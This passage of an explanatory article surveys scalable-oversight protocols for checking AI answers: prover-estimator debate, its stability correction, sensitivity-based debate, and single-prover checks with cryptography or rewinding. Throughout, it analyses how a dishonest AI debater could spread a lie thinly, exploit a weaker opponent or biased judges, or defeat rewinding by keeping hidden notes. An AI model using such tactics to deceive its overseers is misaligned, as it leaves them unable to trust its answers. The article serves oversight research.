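4. Alice picks one subclaim and predicts whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim.

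At the end, the judge says whether the last remaining claim is true, and this answer replaces the probability in step 3. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round counts more than the previous one by a fixed factor, so the last round, which the human judge settles, counts the most.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses where the debate goes next, which was Bob's role in earlier recursive debates. She therefore has to know where Bob's error is, whereas before he had to know where hers was.

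### Ten intervals and one factor

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the range that could contain its smaller factor into ten intervals that look equally likely to contain it. For each interval, she claims that it contains no factor, and exactly one of these ten claims is false.

Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives her answer a probability of practically zero, so she gets no starting reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. With q subclaims, each would have a 1/q chance. Saying "exactly one" matters because treating the ten risks as independent would imply a 35% chance that all ten subclaims are true, which would contradict his first answer.

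Alice now has to pick an interval and predict Bob's error. He has given "no factor here" a probability of 90%. If she says that this is too low, she is right nine times out of ten, but in those cases he is off by only 10 percentage points. The tenth time, the interval does contain the factor, and his probability was 90 points too high. Measured against the truth, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

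If she says "too high" instead, the gains and losses trade places and the average is still zero.

Going one level deeper doesn't help Alice. If she splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob spreads his 10% chance of a factor over them, 1% each. These probabilities still imply a 90% chance that the larger interval contains no factor, so she gains nothing by comparing them with his earlier estimate. If she picks a smaller interval with no factor, his error is only 1/q^2, or one percentage point. When the judge finally divides RSA-2048 by a single number, Alice almost always wins a tiny amount and very occasionally loses nearly the whole stake.

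Bob still knows nothing about where the factor is, but he no longer has to choose a claim to dispute. In the physics debates, he could already say that exactly one of two claims was false, but he didn't know which to dispute. The judge doesn't have to tell 99% from 100% in a single debate, because the scoring separates them over many debates.

The method fails if Alice knows more than Bob. Suppose she made the number herself by multiplying two primes. She can falsely claim that it is prime, pick the interval containing the factor each time, and say that Bob's probability is too high. In the last round, the judge finds a factor where Bob thought there was almost certainly none, and Alice collects nearly the full reward even though her original claim was false.

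A reader raised this possibility in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol in plain words. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were two copies of one model. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob could not defend against. Irving thinks any protocol of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", perhaps by letting Bob see Alice's reasoning.

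### When small errors cannot change the conclusion

Bob can also be the liar, and may try the same trick on an honest Alice by spreading one large lie so thinly over her subclaims that she can gain almost nothing from any of them. Whether this works depends on how much the conclusion can change when each subclaim changes a little.

Suppose the debaters agree that a drug works if more than half of thirty studies are sound and favour it. Twenty of the studies meet both conditions, so at least five of those twenty would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If Bob gives each of them at most a chance ε of being wrong, then by his numbers at most 20ε of them are wrong on average, so the chance that five or more are wrong is at most 20ε/5 = 4ε.

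The number 4 is this argument's stability parameter ρ. In general, an argument has stability parameter ρ if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. An argument is stable if its ρ is small.

In this example, ρ depends on the share of studies that favour the drug, not on the total number. With 3,000 studies, of which two-thirds favour the drug, ρ is still 4. If only 16 of the thirty studies favour the drug, one wrong study is enough to remove the majority, and ρ is 16. If a conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, as in the factoring argument, ρ is q.

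Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. Suppose the drug works, but Bob gives this a probability of only 20%, an error of 80 points. To make his numbers for the studies agree with that 20%, he has to be off by 80/4 = 20 points or more on at least one study. Alice picks the study with the largest error.

Now let each round count four times as much as the one before. An error that is four times smaller then costs Bob just as much. In the shortest possible debate, with one split followed by the judge's decision, let the last round count 1, and let the first round and the starting reward count 1/4 each. An honest Alice earns the following on average:

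| What Bob does | Starting reward | First round | Judge's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 20%, then spreads the lie over the studies | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the second row, Bob's honest probabilities for the studies imply that the drug is certain to work, so Alice gains 80 points in a round with a weight of one quarter. In the third row, Bob's probabilities are consistent, but the judge confirms a study to which he gave only 80%, so Alice gains 20 points in a round with full weight.

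The same calculation works for more splits. After d rounds with a growth factor of ρ, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^d on average, whatever Bob does. This completeness bound holds for a question if she can find an argument for it that has stability ρ at every split, and if she can answer every subclaim that comes up.

The reward shrinks quickly with depth, and for ρ = 4 and five rounds it is 1/1,024 of the final stake. But the chance of finding a flaw in an ordinary recursive debate can shrink much faster. If Alice splits each claim into thirty, the full tree has 30^5 leaves, so a Bob who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 24 million attempts. Training is much more practical if it needs roughly a thousand debates, rather than millions, to detect a difference between honest and dishonest answers.

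### How a limited Bob can find good enough probabilities

In the factoring example, Bob's probabilities were easy to choose because neither debater knew anything about where the factor was. Usually Alice has partial knowledge. She may notice, for example, that Bob's 10% is too low for intervals close to the square root, because many of the numbers in the debates are products of two primes of similar size. She could then gain some reward by always picking those intervals.

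However, Bob can consult a copy of Alice. If she can predict his errors from some pattern, he can use the same pattern to correct his probabilities before she sees them. She may then find another pattern, and he corrects for that too. The soundness proof shows that this has to stop, because each correction moves his probabilities closer to the true answers by at least a certain amount, averaged over the questions.

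At the end, the true answers are computationally indistinguishable from random answers drawn with Bob's probabilities, meaning that no test Alice has the computing power to run can distinguish them except by a small margin δ. The probabilities may still be far from the truth, and Bob still says 90% for an interval that contains no factor. But if Alice can't tell whether his probabilities are too high or too low, she gains almost nothing by guessing.

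Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice. Making a correction in the right direction requires knowing the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that computing them can take exponential time. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. People would have to find him through training that rewards and penalises him but never shows him the true answers to most subclaims.

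His size depends heavily on q. To say things like "exactly one is false", he needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. The number of corrections grows in proportion to 2^q, each correction changes up to 2^q probabilities, and each change requires a test that may have to read the whole list of 2^q. Multiplying these gives the factor 2^(3q) in his size.

For q = 2 the factor is 64. For q = 10 it is about a billion, and for the thirty drug studies it is about 10^27. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only if each claim has only a few subclaims. But an argument can't gain much from stability when q is small. With six studies, of which four favour the drug, ρ is still 4, and a tree with five levels has 6^5 = 7,776 leaves. The reward of 1/1,024 is not much better than the 1/7,776 that a random search achieves.

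The number of corrections also grows with 1/δ^2, and δ has to be small compared with the tiny reward for honesty. In that five-level debate, keeping Alice's wrong answers below 1% would require a precision of roughly one in 100,000, which multiplies the bound by ten billion. Writing out all 7,776 leaves would take far less computation. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained neural network does not store a separate probability for each combination. But the proof gives no reason to expect a saving on arguments of this size.

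### An average over questions, and a Bob who moves second

The soundness bound limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any fixed strategy of hers, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^d + η

Here η is a small allowance for what Alice can still gain from Bob's errors over the whole debate, and Bob can reduce it with more computation. If η is small enough, every wrong answer reduces what she earns. If she is right 90% of the time, she earns at most about 90% of what an honest Alice can earn. This bound holds even if her arguments are unstable and her subclaims can't be answered.

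The guarantee is an average over all the questions in training. If Alice can exploit Bob on one question in a million, her average gain is at most about a millionth of the total stakes, which may be too little for the proof to require a correction. She could also get lucky and pick an interval where his error helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that Alice doesn't gain on average by lying over many debates, so training should produce an Alice who seldom lies. They don't prove that the judge can tell who is right in any single debate, which makes the result less useful to someone who has one important question and wants to know whether its answer is correct.

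The proof first fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs Bob's from it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply. An honest Alice has one strategy that works against every Bob, but an honest Bob needs a strategy fitted to the Alice he faces, because his corrections depend on the patterns she can recognise. If training changes her, he may have to learn new probabilities. For example, he may have learned to give intervals near the square root a higher chance of containing the factor. If Alice then switches to numbers whose prime factors have very different sizes, this correction becomes an error that she can exploit.

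Li and colleagues consider this guarantee much weaker than one in which honesty is the best strategy against any opponent, and they expect it to be harder to achieve by training. Their protocol from October 2026 offers the stronger guarantee for the same class of problems.

### Correct arguments that lose

Take the contract that is acceptable only if people approve all 1,000 of its clauses. Suppose they would approve every one, and Alice honestly says so. Bob says that the contract is certainly unacceptable, that exactly one clause is bad, and that each clause is equally likely to be the bad one. His probabilities are consistent, and he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on each clause. With the same stakes as in the drug example, Alice earns 0.001 instead of 0.25.

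Bob would say the same if the contract did contain one bad clause that neither debater could find. The strategy that protects the judge against an obfuscated argument thus also defeats an honest argument of the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this to keep their protocol sound. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. They describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety, since without it people lose a correct answer but do not end up with a false one.

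Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim. If she also knows unstable ones, training should teach her not to use them. To argue for the drug, she could use a long chain of chemical reasoning in which every step has to hold, or the thirty trials, which would still support the drug if four of the twenty favourable results were wrong. Under these rules she should choose the trials. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway when the steps rest on fuzzy human judgement. They compare stability to the checks in scientific meta-analyses, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

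This is a good reason to prefer the trials, but some true claims are delicate by nature. A program with one security hole is insecure, however good the rest of the code is, and a mathematical proof with one invalid step doesn't establish its conclusion. If Alice claims that a program has no security holes, she can add tests, but each test covers only part of the program, and her claim is still true only if every part is sound.

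In the same comment thread, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that requiring stability would exclude arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes thinks the key factor is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the tree. An argument can provide this evidence quickly by being stable, short, or some combination of the two.

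Irving added the requirement that Alice must know the answers to her subclaims. Without this requirement, the algebra behind sum-check could make almost anything stable, because a false claim makes the polynomial wrong at nearly every point, and each point is a separate piece of evidence. But only an all-powerful Alice could compute the values at those points.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the judges of the last round are biased, for example if they tend to believe anything that sounds cheerful. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she can lead the debate to a cheerful falsehood. Bob then loses whether he predicts the biased answer, which makes his probabilities inconsistent, or tells the truth and is contradicted by the judge. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. Debate is a faster way to evaluate a whole tree of human judgements, so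 improving the debate method doesn't help if the tree itself gives the wrong answer.

### The error in the first version

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras wrote the June 2025 preprint. Its main theorem was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the revised version, dated 23 July 2026.

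The first version defined stability by how much the conclusion could change if Bob's conditional probabilities were slightly off, meaning his probability for each subclaim given any outcome of the earlier ones. The revised version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each subclaim, ignoring the others.

The two definitions differ when errors are linked. Suppose Bob gives each of the twenty favourable drug studies a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 4%, so the drug keeps its majority with a probability of about 96%. But Bob can instead say that there is a 60% chance that every study is right and a 40% chance that a random group of five is wrong. Each study still has a 90% chance of being right, because its chance of being wrong is a quarter of 40%, but the drug now keeps its majority with a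 probability of only 60%.

The old definition does not cover this second Bob, so it overstated how stable arguments are when Bob links his errors. Once he has said that one study is wrong, he gives the others a much higher probability of being wrong too. His conditional probabilities are therefore far from the truth, even though every marginal probability is within 10 points of it. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that in a stable argument, 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, for example, 95% confidence in the main claim, but under the corrected definition, ρ = 4 guarantees only 60%.

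Barnes's answer to Kwa also refers to the old definition, which Barnes read as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The revised definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, but the honest reward then shrinks by the same factor. It now allows a two-part argument in which both parts must hold, with ρ = 2. After d levels of splits, that factor becomes 2^d, which is also the number of leaves, so this saves no work compared with searching every leaf.

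The correction also weakens a remedy that the 2025 post offered for unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that if enough independent evidence supports every human judgement in an argument, some version of the argument is stable. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts by taking majority votes. For the contract, Alice could ask nine experts about each clause and accept the majority opinion.

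This works very well if the experts make independent mistakes. But under the marginal definition, Bob may say that exactly one clause is bad and that all nine experts are wrong about it. His probability for each opinion is still off by only a tenth of a percentage point, and Alice is no better off than before. However much evidence there is for each step, one bad step still ruins the conclusion. Extra evidence does help when it supports the conclusion itself, as in the thirty drug studies.

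Even the original remedy needed someone to establish that the evidence was independent. Thirty trials that all use the same faulty blood test may look like thirty pieces of evidence but are closer to one. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent, and left the question open.

### How much this changes the problem

In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. Barnes found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading and expected the authors to change it in the next version. The revised version has the same title, although its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

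Jacob Pfau, who was working with Irving on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes to explain. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from the paper, namely that these arguments threaten only completeness. He wondered whether Barnes already knew this or was concerned that the Bob in the proof needs too much computing power to matter in practice.

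Barnes had always thought of the obfuscated arguments problem as one of completeness, since a judge can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is keeping the honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. Barnes did not think prover-estimator debate solved the examples Barnes and Christiano gave in 2020.

The contract illustrates Barnes's point, but the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments. It also accepts a long argument if enough of it can be wrong without affecting the conclusion. How useful this is depends on how many true claims have such arguments, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their result does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

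Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable for either of two reasons. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice because they are hard to construct for most claims. Barnes considered it plausible that the general recipe from 2020 does not work. Second, the things debaters know may usually have short, stable arguments. The honest side in the physics debates may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes found it easy to think of counterexamples to this second possibility. In one from Christiano, a system learns to translate a language without any example translations, and it may know what a sentence means without having any compact argument for it.

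The other possibility is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. It could accept the proof behind the primality test, whose lemmas match concepts that mathematicians have, and reject the argument about intervals, even though both need every step to hold. Barnes thought such a protocol would let people trust some long and unstable arguments, but would still miss anything a model knows but has no argument for that people can understand.

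Irving agreed with Barnes, saying that the follow-up experiments on debate had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving said the institute hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets that test for the problem. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to measure whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

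Pfau was mainly interested in the resources debate would require. He expected that language models trained on tasks with checkable answers would also do reasonably well on looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. Debate would then be worth using if it made those answers more reliable without requiring too many resources. To find out how often stable arguments exist, he proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't tell which proof the textbook uses by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for naturalness would look like.

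## Rejecting arguments that depend on every step, and the limits of checking

Prover-estimator debate discourages delicate arguments indirectly, because an honest Alice who relies on one receives almost no reward. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that lets Bob reject such arguments outright. If he shows that a small enough number of wrong subclaims would overturn Alice's conclusion, she loses at once, even if all her subclaims are true. If her argument passes this test, Bob has a fair chance of exposing a lie without knowing anything about the subject.

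In their example, an AI system called Alice has done a social science research project and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 claims at random, and his chance of picking a false one is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

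Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false claim is then enough to remove the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check them all to be sure. Under the new rules he doesn't have to, because Alice loses once he points out how thin her majority is.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues apply this rule to any kind of argument by using a measure from query complexity, the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Let f be the agreed rule that turns the answers to q subclaims into a conclusion, and let z be Alice's answers. A set of subclaims B is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the conclusion. In the first example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive block.

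Now give each sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this condition allows:

fbs_z(f) = max Σ_B w_B, where Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i

These weights describe the best way to hide a lie. A liar can choose one block at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and give false answers to everything in it. The conclusion is then always false, but each answer is false with probability at most 1/fbs.

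Bob needs weights too, but he puts them on single subclaims. He gives subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and he keeps the total as small as possible:

fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i, where Σ_(i in B) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

Both are linear programs, meaning they maximise or minimise a sum under constraints that are also sums. The second is the dual of the first, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimal value. The liar's best plan for hiding and Bob's best plan for searching both achieve this value, which is the smallest possible stability parameter ρ from prover-estimator debate.

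For an "and" of n true subclaims, every single subclaim is a sensitive block, so the sensitivity is n. For a majority, it depends on how comfortable the majority is:

| Alice's argument | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must hold | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
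| Majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority, 99 of 99 in favour | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

In these examples, Bob gives the same weight to every subclaim that supports the conclusion, but in others he should not. Suppose a drug works if a certain blood test is reliable and at least five of nine trials that used it are favourable. Alice says that the test is reliable and all nine trials are favourable. One wrong answer about the blood test overturns her conclusion, but it takes five wrong answers about the trials. The best weights are 1 for the blood test and 1/5 for each trial, for a total of 2.8, so Bob picks the blood test about 36% of the time and each trial about 7% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, his chance of picking a false answer is at least about 36%, whether she lied about the blood test or the trials. If he picked evenly among the ten subclaims,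 he would miss a lie about the blood test nine times out of ten.

### The rules and the proof

The debaters and the judge first agree on the rule f, a limit ρ and the number of splits d. Alice then answers the question, and each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says of each whether it is true. If her answers do not lead to her conclusion under the rule f, she loses.
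2. Bob computes the sensitivity of her split. If it is greater than ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights. The debate continues on Alice's answer to that subclaim.

After d splits, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice wins if the judge's answer agrees with hers, and otherwise Bob wins.

An honest Alice always wins, whichever subclaims Bob picks, if she can find a tree in which each split stays within the limit and can answer every subclaim that comes up.

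To see why a dishonest Alice loses often enough, suppose that her answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly. B contains at least one subclaim, because correct answers to all of them would have given the correct conclusion. Reversing her answers in B gives the true answers, which lead to the opposite conclusion, so B is a sensitive block. Bob's weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all his weights together add up to at most ρ, since otherwise she would already have lost. So:

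P(Bob picks a false answer) = Σ_(i in B) t_i / Σ_i t_i ≥ 1/ρ

If he picks a false answer, Alice has to defend it in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. With probability at least 1/ρ^d, she either breaks a rule along the way or is still defending something false when the judge answers. Bob never needs to learn which of her answers are false, as long as she commits to all of them before he picks.

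With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, the full tree has 99^3 = 970,299 leaves. A single run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so catching one takes at most 64 runs on average, and the judge answers one question in each. For a 99% chance of catching a lie, 293 runs are enough. Alice does more work than the judge because she answers 297 subclaims per run. Over 293 runs she gives about 87,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number of leaves.

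The saving is possible because a false argument of this kind must contain many errors. If each split has a majority of 66 out of 99, a false conclusion requires 17 false subclaims, and each of those requires 17 more, so after three levels of splits at least 17^3 = 4,913 leaves are false. Barnes and Christiano had already recognised in 2020 that debaters can find flaws by chance in arguments like this, and the new protocol requires Alice to use only such arguments.

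These figures assume that an honest Alice never makes a mistake. If she wrongly predicts the judge's final answer once in 1,000 runs, she has a 25% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs, so a judge who rejects her claim after a single loss would often reject a true one. The judge could instead count her losses, since a liar loses at least 16 runs in 1,000, but would need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a liar.

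### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate limits only Alice's average gain from lying across questions. In the new protocol, the chance of catching her in a lie is at least 1/ρ^d on every question, so someone with one important question can repeat the debate until the remaining doubt is small enough.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. Bob no longer has to adapt his strategy to Alice's, because his weights depend only on the rule and the answers he sees.

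For a majority, Bob can work out these weights in his head. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, his effort could grow by a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 for 99 papers. More complicated rules may still be hard for him. With q subclaims there can be almost 2^q sensitive blocks, and each adds a constraint to his linear program. The theorems of Li and colleagues limit the time Alice needs, but not the time Bob needs.

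Bob uses no knowledge of the subject, so the judge could let an ordinary program play his part. The guarantee would then not depend on a second AI system being honest. If Bob does recognise a false subclaim, the judge could let him choose it. An honest Alice would still win, whichever subclaim he picked.

The new protocol does not extend the range of questions that debate can settle. If Alice defends a contract by claiming that people would approve all 1,000 of its clauses, her argument has a sensitivity of 1,000, and she loses immediately if the limit is 4. The judge could raise the limit to 1,000, but the protocol would then catch a lie in only one of every 1,000 runs, so people might as well read every clause.

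### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that a checker can't avoid asking this many questions as long as human judgement is a black box. Their result about a tree with one false leaf among 1,024 is a special case. The general result applies to any tree in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question for people. For any checker that asks m questions, there is a way to make the conclusion false that changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

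The proof uses the liar's plan for hiding. In a case where the conclusion is true, the checker has some probability of asking about each leaf, and these probabilities add up to at most m. The liar picks a block of leaves to falsify by using its weights to select subclaims at the top of the tree, each with a probability of at most 1/ρ, and then selecting subclaims within those in the same way. After d splits, each leaf has at most a 1/ρ^d chance of being in the block, so the checker's probabilities for the leaves in the block add up to at most m/ρ^d on average. At least one possible block has a total no higher than this average. Changing the true answers in that block makes the conclusion false, but the checker notices only if it asks about one of those leaves.

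A checker that is right at least 90% of the time in both cases needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, which is 52 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. The protocol reaches the same reliability with 147 runs, so a better design could reduce the number of questions by at most about two-thirds.

This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks only one question, because the lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In that protocol, Bob has to know the right answer at every leaf before he can point to the wrong one, and for this tree that means 970,299 answers.

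The theorem applies to one given tree, and Alice can use a different argument for the same conclusion if she knows one with lower sensitivity. The theorem also assumes that Bob can learn about the leaves only by asking, which is false if, for example, he can see at a glance that a paper is flawed. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits of what she can compute. Such a protocol might accept long arguments in which the debaters would notice any flaw, as Barnes hoped. The other possibility is to drop the black-box assumption, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would work for people, because they would require reading the code of human judgement.

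### Checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues would rather avoid debate, and in July 2026 they published protocols in which the judge questions only Alice. A debate is useful only if training gives both models a reason to argue properly, the models are equally able, and one of them tells the truth. The last condition worries Chen and colleagues most, because it depends on a hope from 2018 that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

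Such protocols cannot work for every computation that relies on human judgement. Barbara and colleagues proved that the judge sometimes has to ask almost as many questions as the computation itself does. They also proved that, for some claims that something exists, Alice's messages have to be about as long as the thing she claims to have found, even if the judge is allowed to ask as many questions as the computation does.

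*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the kind of computation that causes the difficulty. Its example is a table with one row for each of 2^100 possible molecules and one column for each of 100 laboratory tests. A zero means the molecule passes the test, and every entry is an independent random bit. Alice claims that some molecule passes all 100 tests. If none does, she can pick any row, pretend it contains only zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest prover would send if it did. The judge can detect this only by testing that molecule, so it has to find out which one it is. The name of a row is 100 bits long, so the judge cannot identify the molecule from messages that carry much less information.

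Chiesa and colleagues were interested in what this means for privacy. A company may want to show a partner that its secret molecule passes the tests without revealing the molecule. They prove that no protocol can do this for every computation with an oracle, even with a second debater.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their fastest protocol for such computations works as follows:

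1. Alice carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. She cannot change an entry afterwards without breaking the cryptography.
3. She proves that the listed answers lead to the result she claims. This step needs no human judgement, because the answers are now ordinary data, so a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 is enough.
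4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

Suppose Alice has reviewed 3,000 drug studies and says that 2,000 are sound and favourable. At least 500 of her answers, or one in six, would have to be wrong to overturn this majority. If the judge checks twelve random answers, the chance of missing every error is (5/6)^12, or about 11%. With 36 checks it is about 0.14%.

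In a version without cryptography, even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot cheat, but the judge has to work harder, especially if later questions depend on earlier answers. Alice has to send checksums of all the parts of her list at the start and show at each stage that she has kept to them, because otherwise she could adjust one part to fit another.

The judge spreads these checks evenly over all the answers, which makes robustness a stricter condition than low sensitivity. In the drug example with the blood test, one wrong answer out of ten is enough to overturn the conclusion, and checking all ten takes less work than making twenty random checks. Li and colleagues' Bob knows where to concentrate and needs about three tries on average. Their protocol can also continue with one subclaim at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues' prover has to carry out a complete computation that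 everyone has described in advance, so it still can't handle an argument that is too long to write out. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check a task when the judge has no such description.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. As in prover-estimator debate, this protects against scattered mistakes but does not help with the contract. However many people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, changing just over half of the answers about one clause overturns the result, so the result is never robust to errors in more than one answer in 2,000. The judge would need more than 4,000 checks, while one person could read all the clauses with 1,000.

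### Saved copies instead of cryptography

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient way to check robust computations. Like the physics debates, where Bob could question a saved copy of Alice, their method relies on saving her state. The judge saves it after Alice has fixed her list, then restores it before asking for each entry. Alice cannot adapt her answer to the other questions because she does not remember them, so the saved state replaces the fingerprint.

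One reason to avoid cryptography is that its assumptions may fail. Guan and colleagues point to AI-discovered results from October 2026 that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are. If correct, the results also lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. But rewinding requires Alice to have no outside storage. If she can save a note that survives when the judge restores her state, the guarantee no longer holds.

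They tested the protocol with the kind of classifier that judged the 2018 debates about handwritten digits. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. As the number of selections grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of questions the judge asked stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as the computation itself, but the prover took about 60 times as long.

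The number of questions is impressive, but this task did not need the prover. As Guan and colleagues point out, a judge could estimate such a majority by showing the classifier about as many random selections. The protocol would be useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, but the experiment included none. The researchers also chose 50 images for which the vote was clear. The experiment shows that the protocol runs efficiently, but it gives no evidence that realistic tasks are robust.

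### Other kinds of oracle

The second exception in Chen and colleagues' work concerns the oracle instead of the computation. If the oracle follows a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs to ask only one question, even when the result depends on every answer.

Alice fits one polynomial G through all the questions in her list, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. She does the same for the answers with a polynomial F, and commits to both. The judge picks a random number u, asks her for G(u) and F(u), and checks with the oracle that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If one listed answer is false, F differs from the polynomial of correct answers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a single false answer makes F wrong almost everywhere, as in sum-check, and a random u will almost certainly expose it.

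A person cannot act as such an oracle, because G(u) is usually a meaningless number and not a question. A database can act as one, because any table of zeros and ones can be extended to a polynomial in a standard way. But someone the judge trusts has to compute that polynomial's value at u, which may require going through the whole database.

Chiesa and colleagues propose a different change to the oracle, having it sign its answers. A laboratory, for example, could attach a digital signature to each test result. Alice can then prove that she holds a genuine answer to every question, and the judge can verify this quickly without repeating any test. The method works for every computation, keeps the data secret, and requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust result. However, the judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results.

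Signatures help little if the aim is to reduce the number of human judgements needed. In a debate, Alice predicts what people would say, and the judge asks them about only a few points. Nobody can sign a prediction on those people's behalf, so to prove with signatures that people approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, Alice would first need 1,000 signed approvals.

### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is usually valid only if every step is valid. A 10,000-step proof fails if any one step is invalid, so its sensitivity is 10,000. Repeatedly halving the proof, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe for long computations, does not help. Each split has a sensitivity of just 2, but 10,000 steps need 14 levels of splits, which multiply the sensitivity to 2^14, or 16,384, so the debate would take more work than reading the proof.

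Because human judgement is imprecise, it is reasonable to reject an argument that rests on a majority of 50 papers out of 99, since misjudging one paper could reverse the result. But mathematicians do not distrust a proof merely for depending on every step, because they expect each step to be exactly right.

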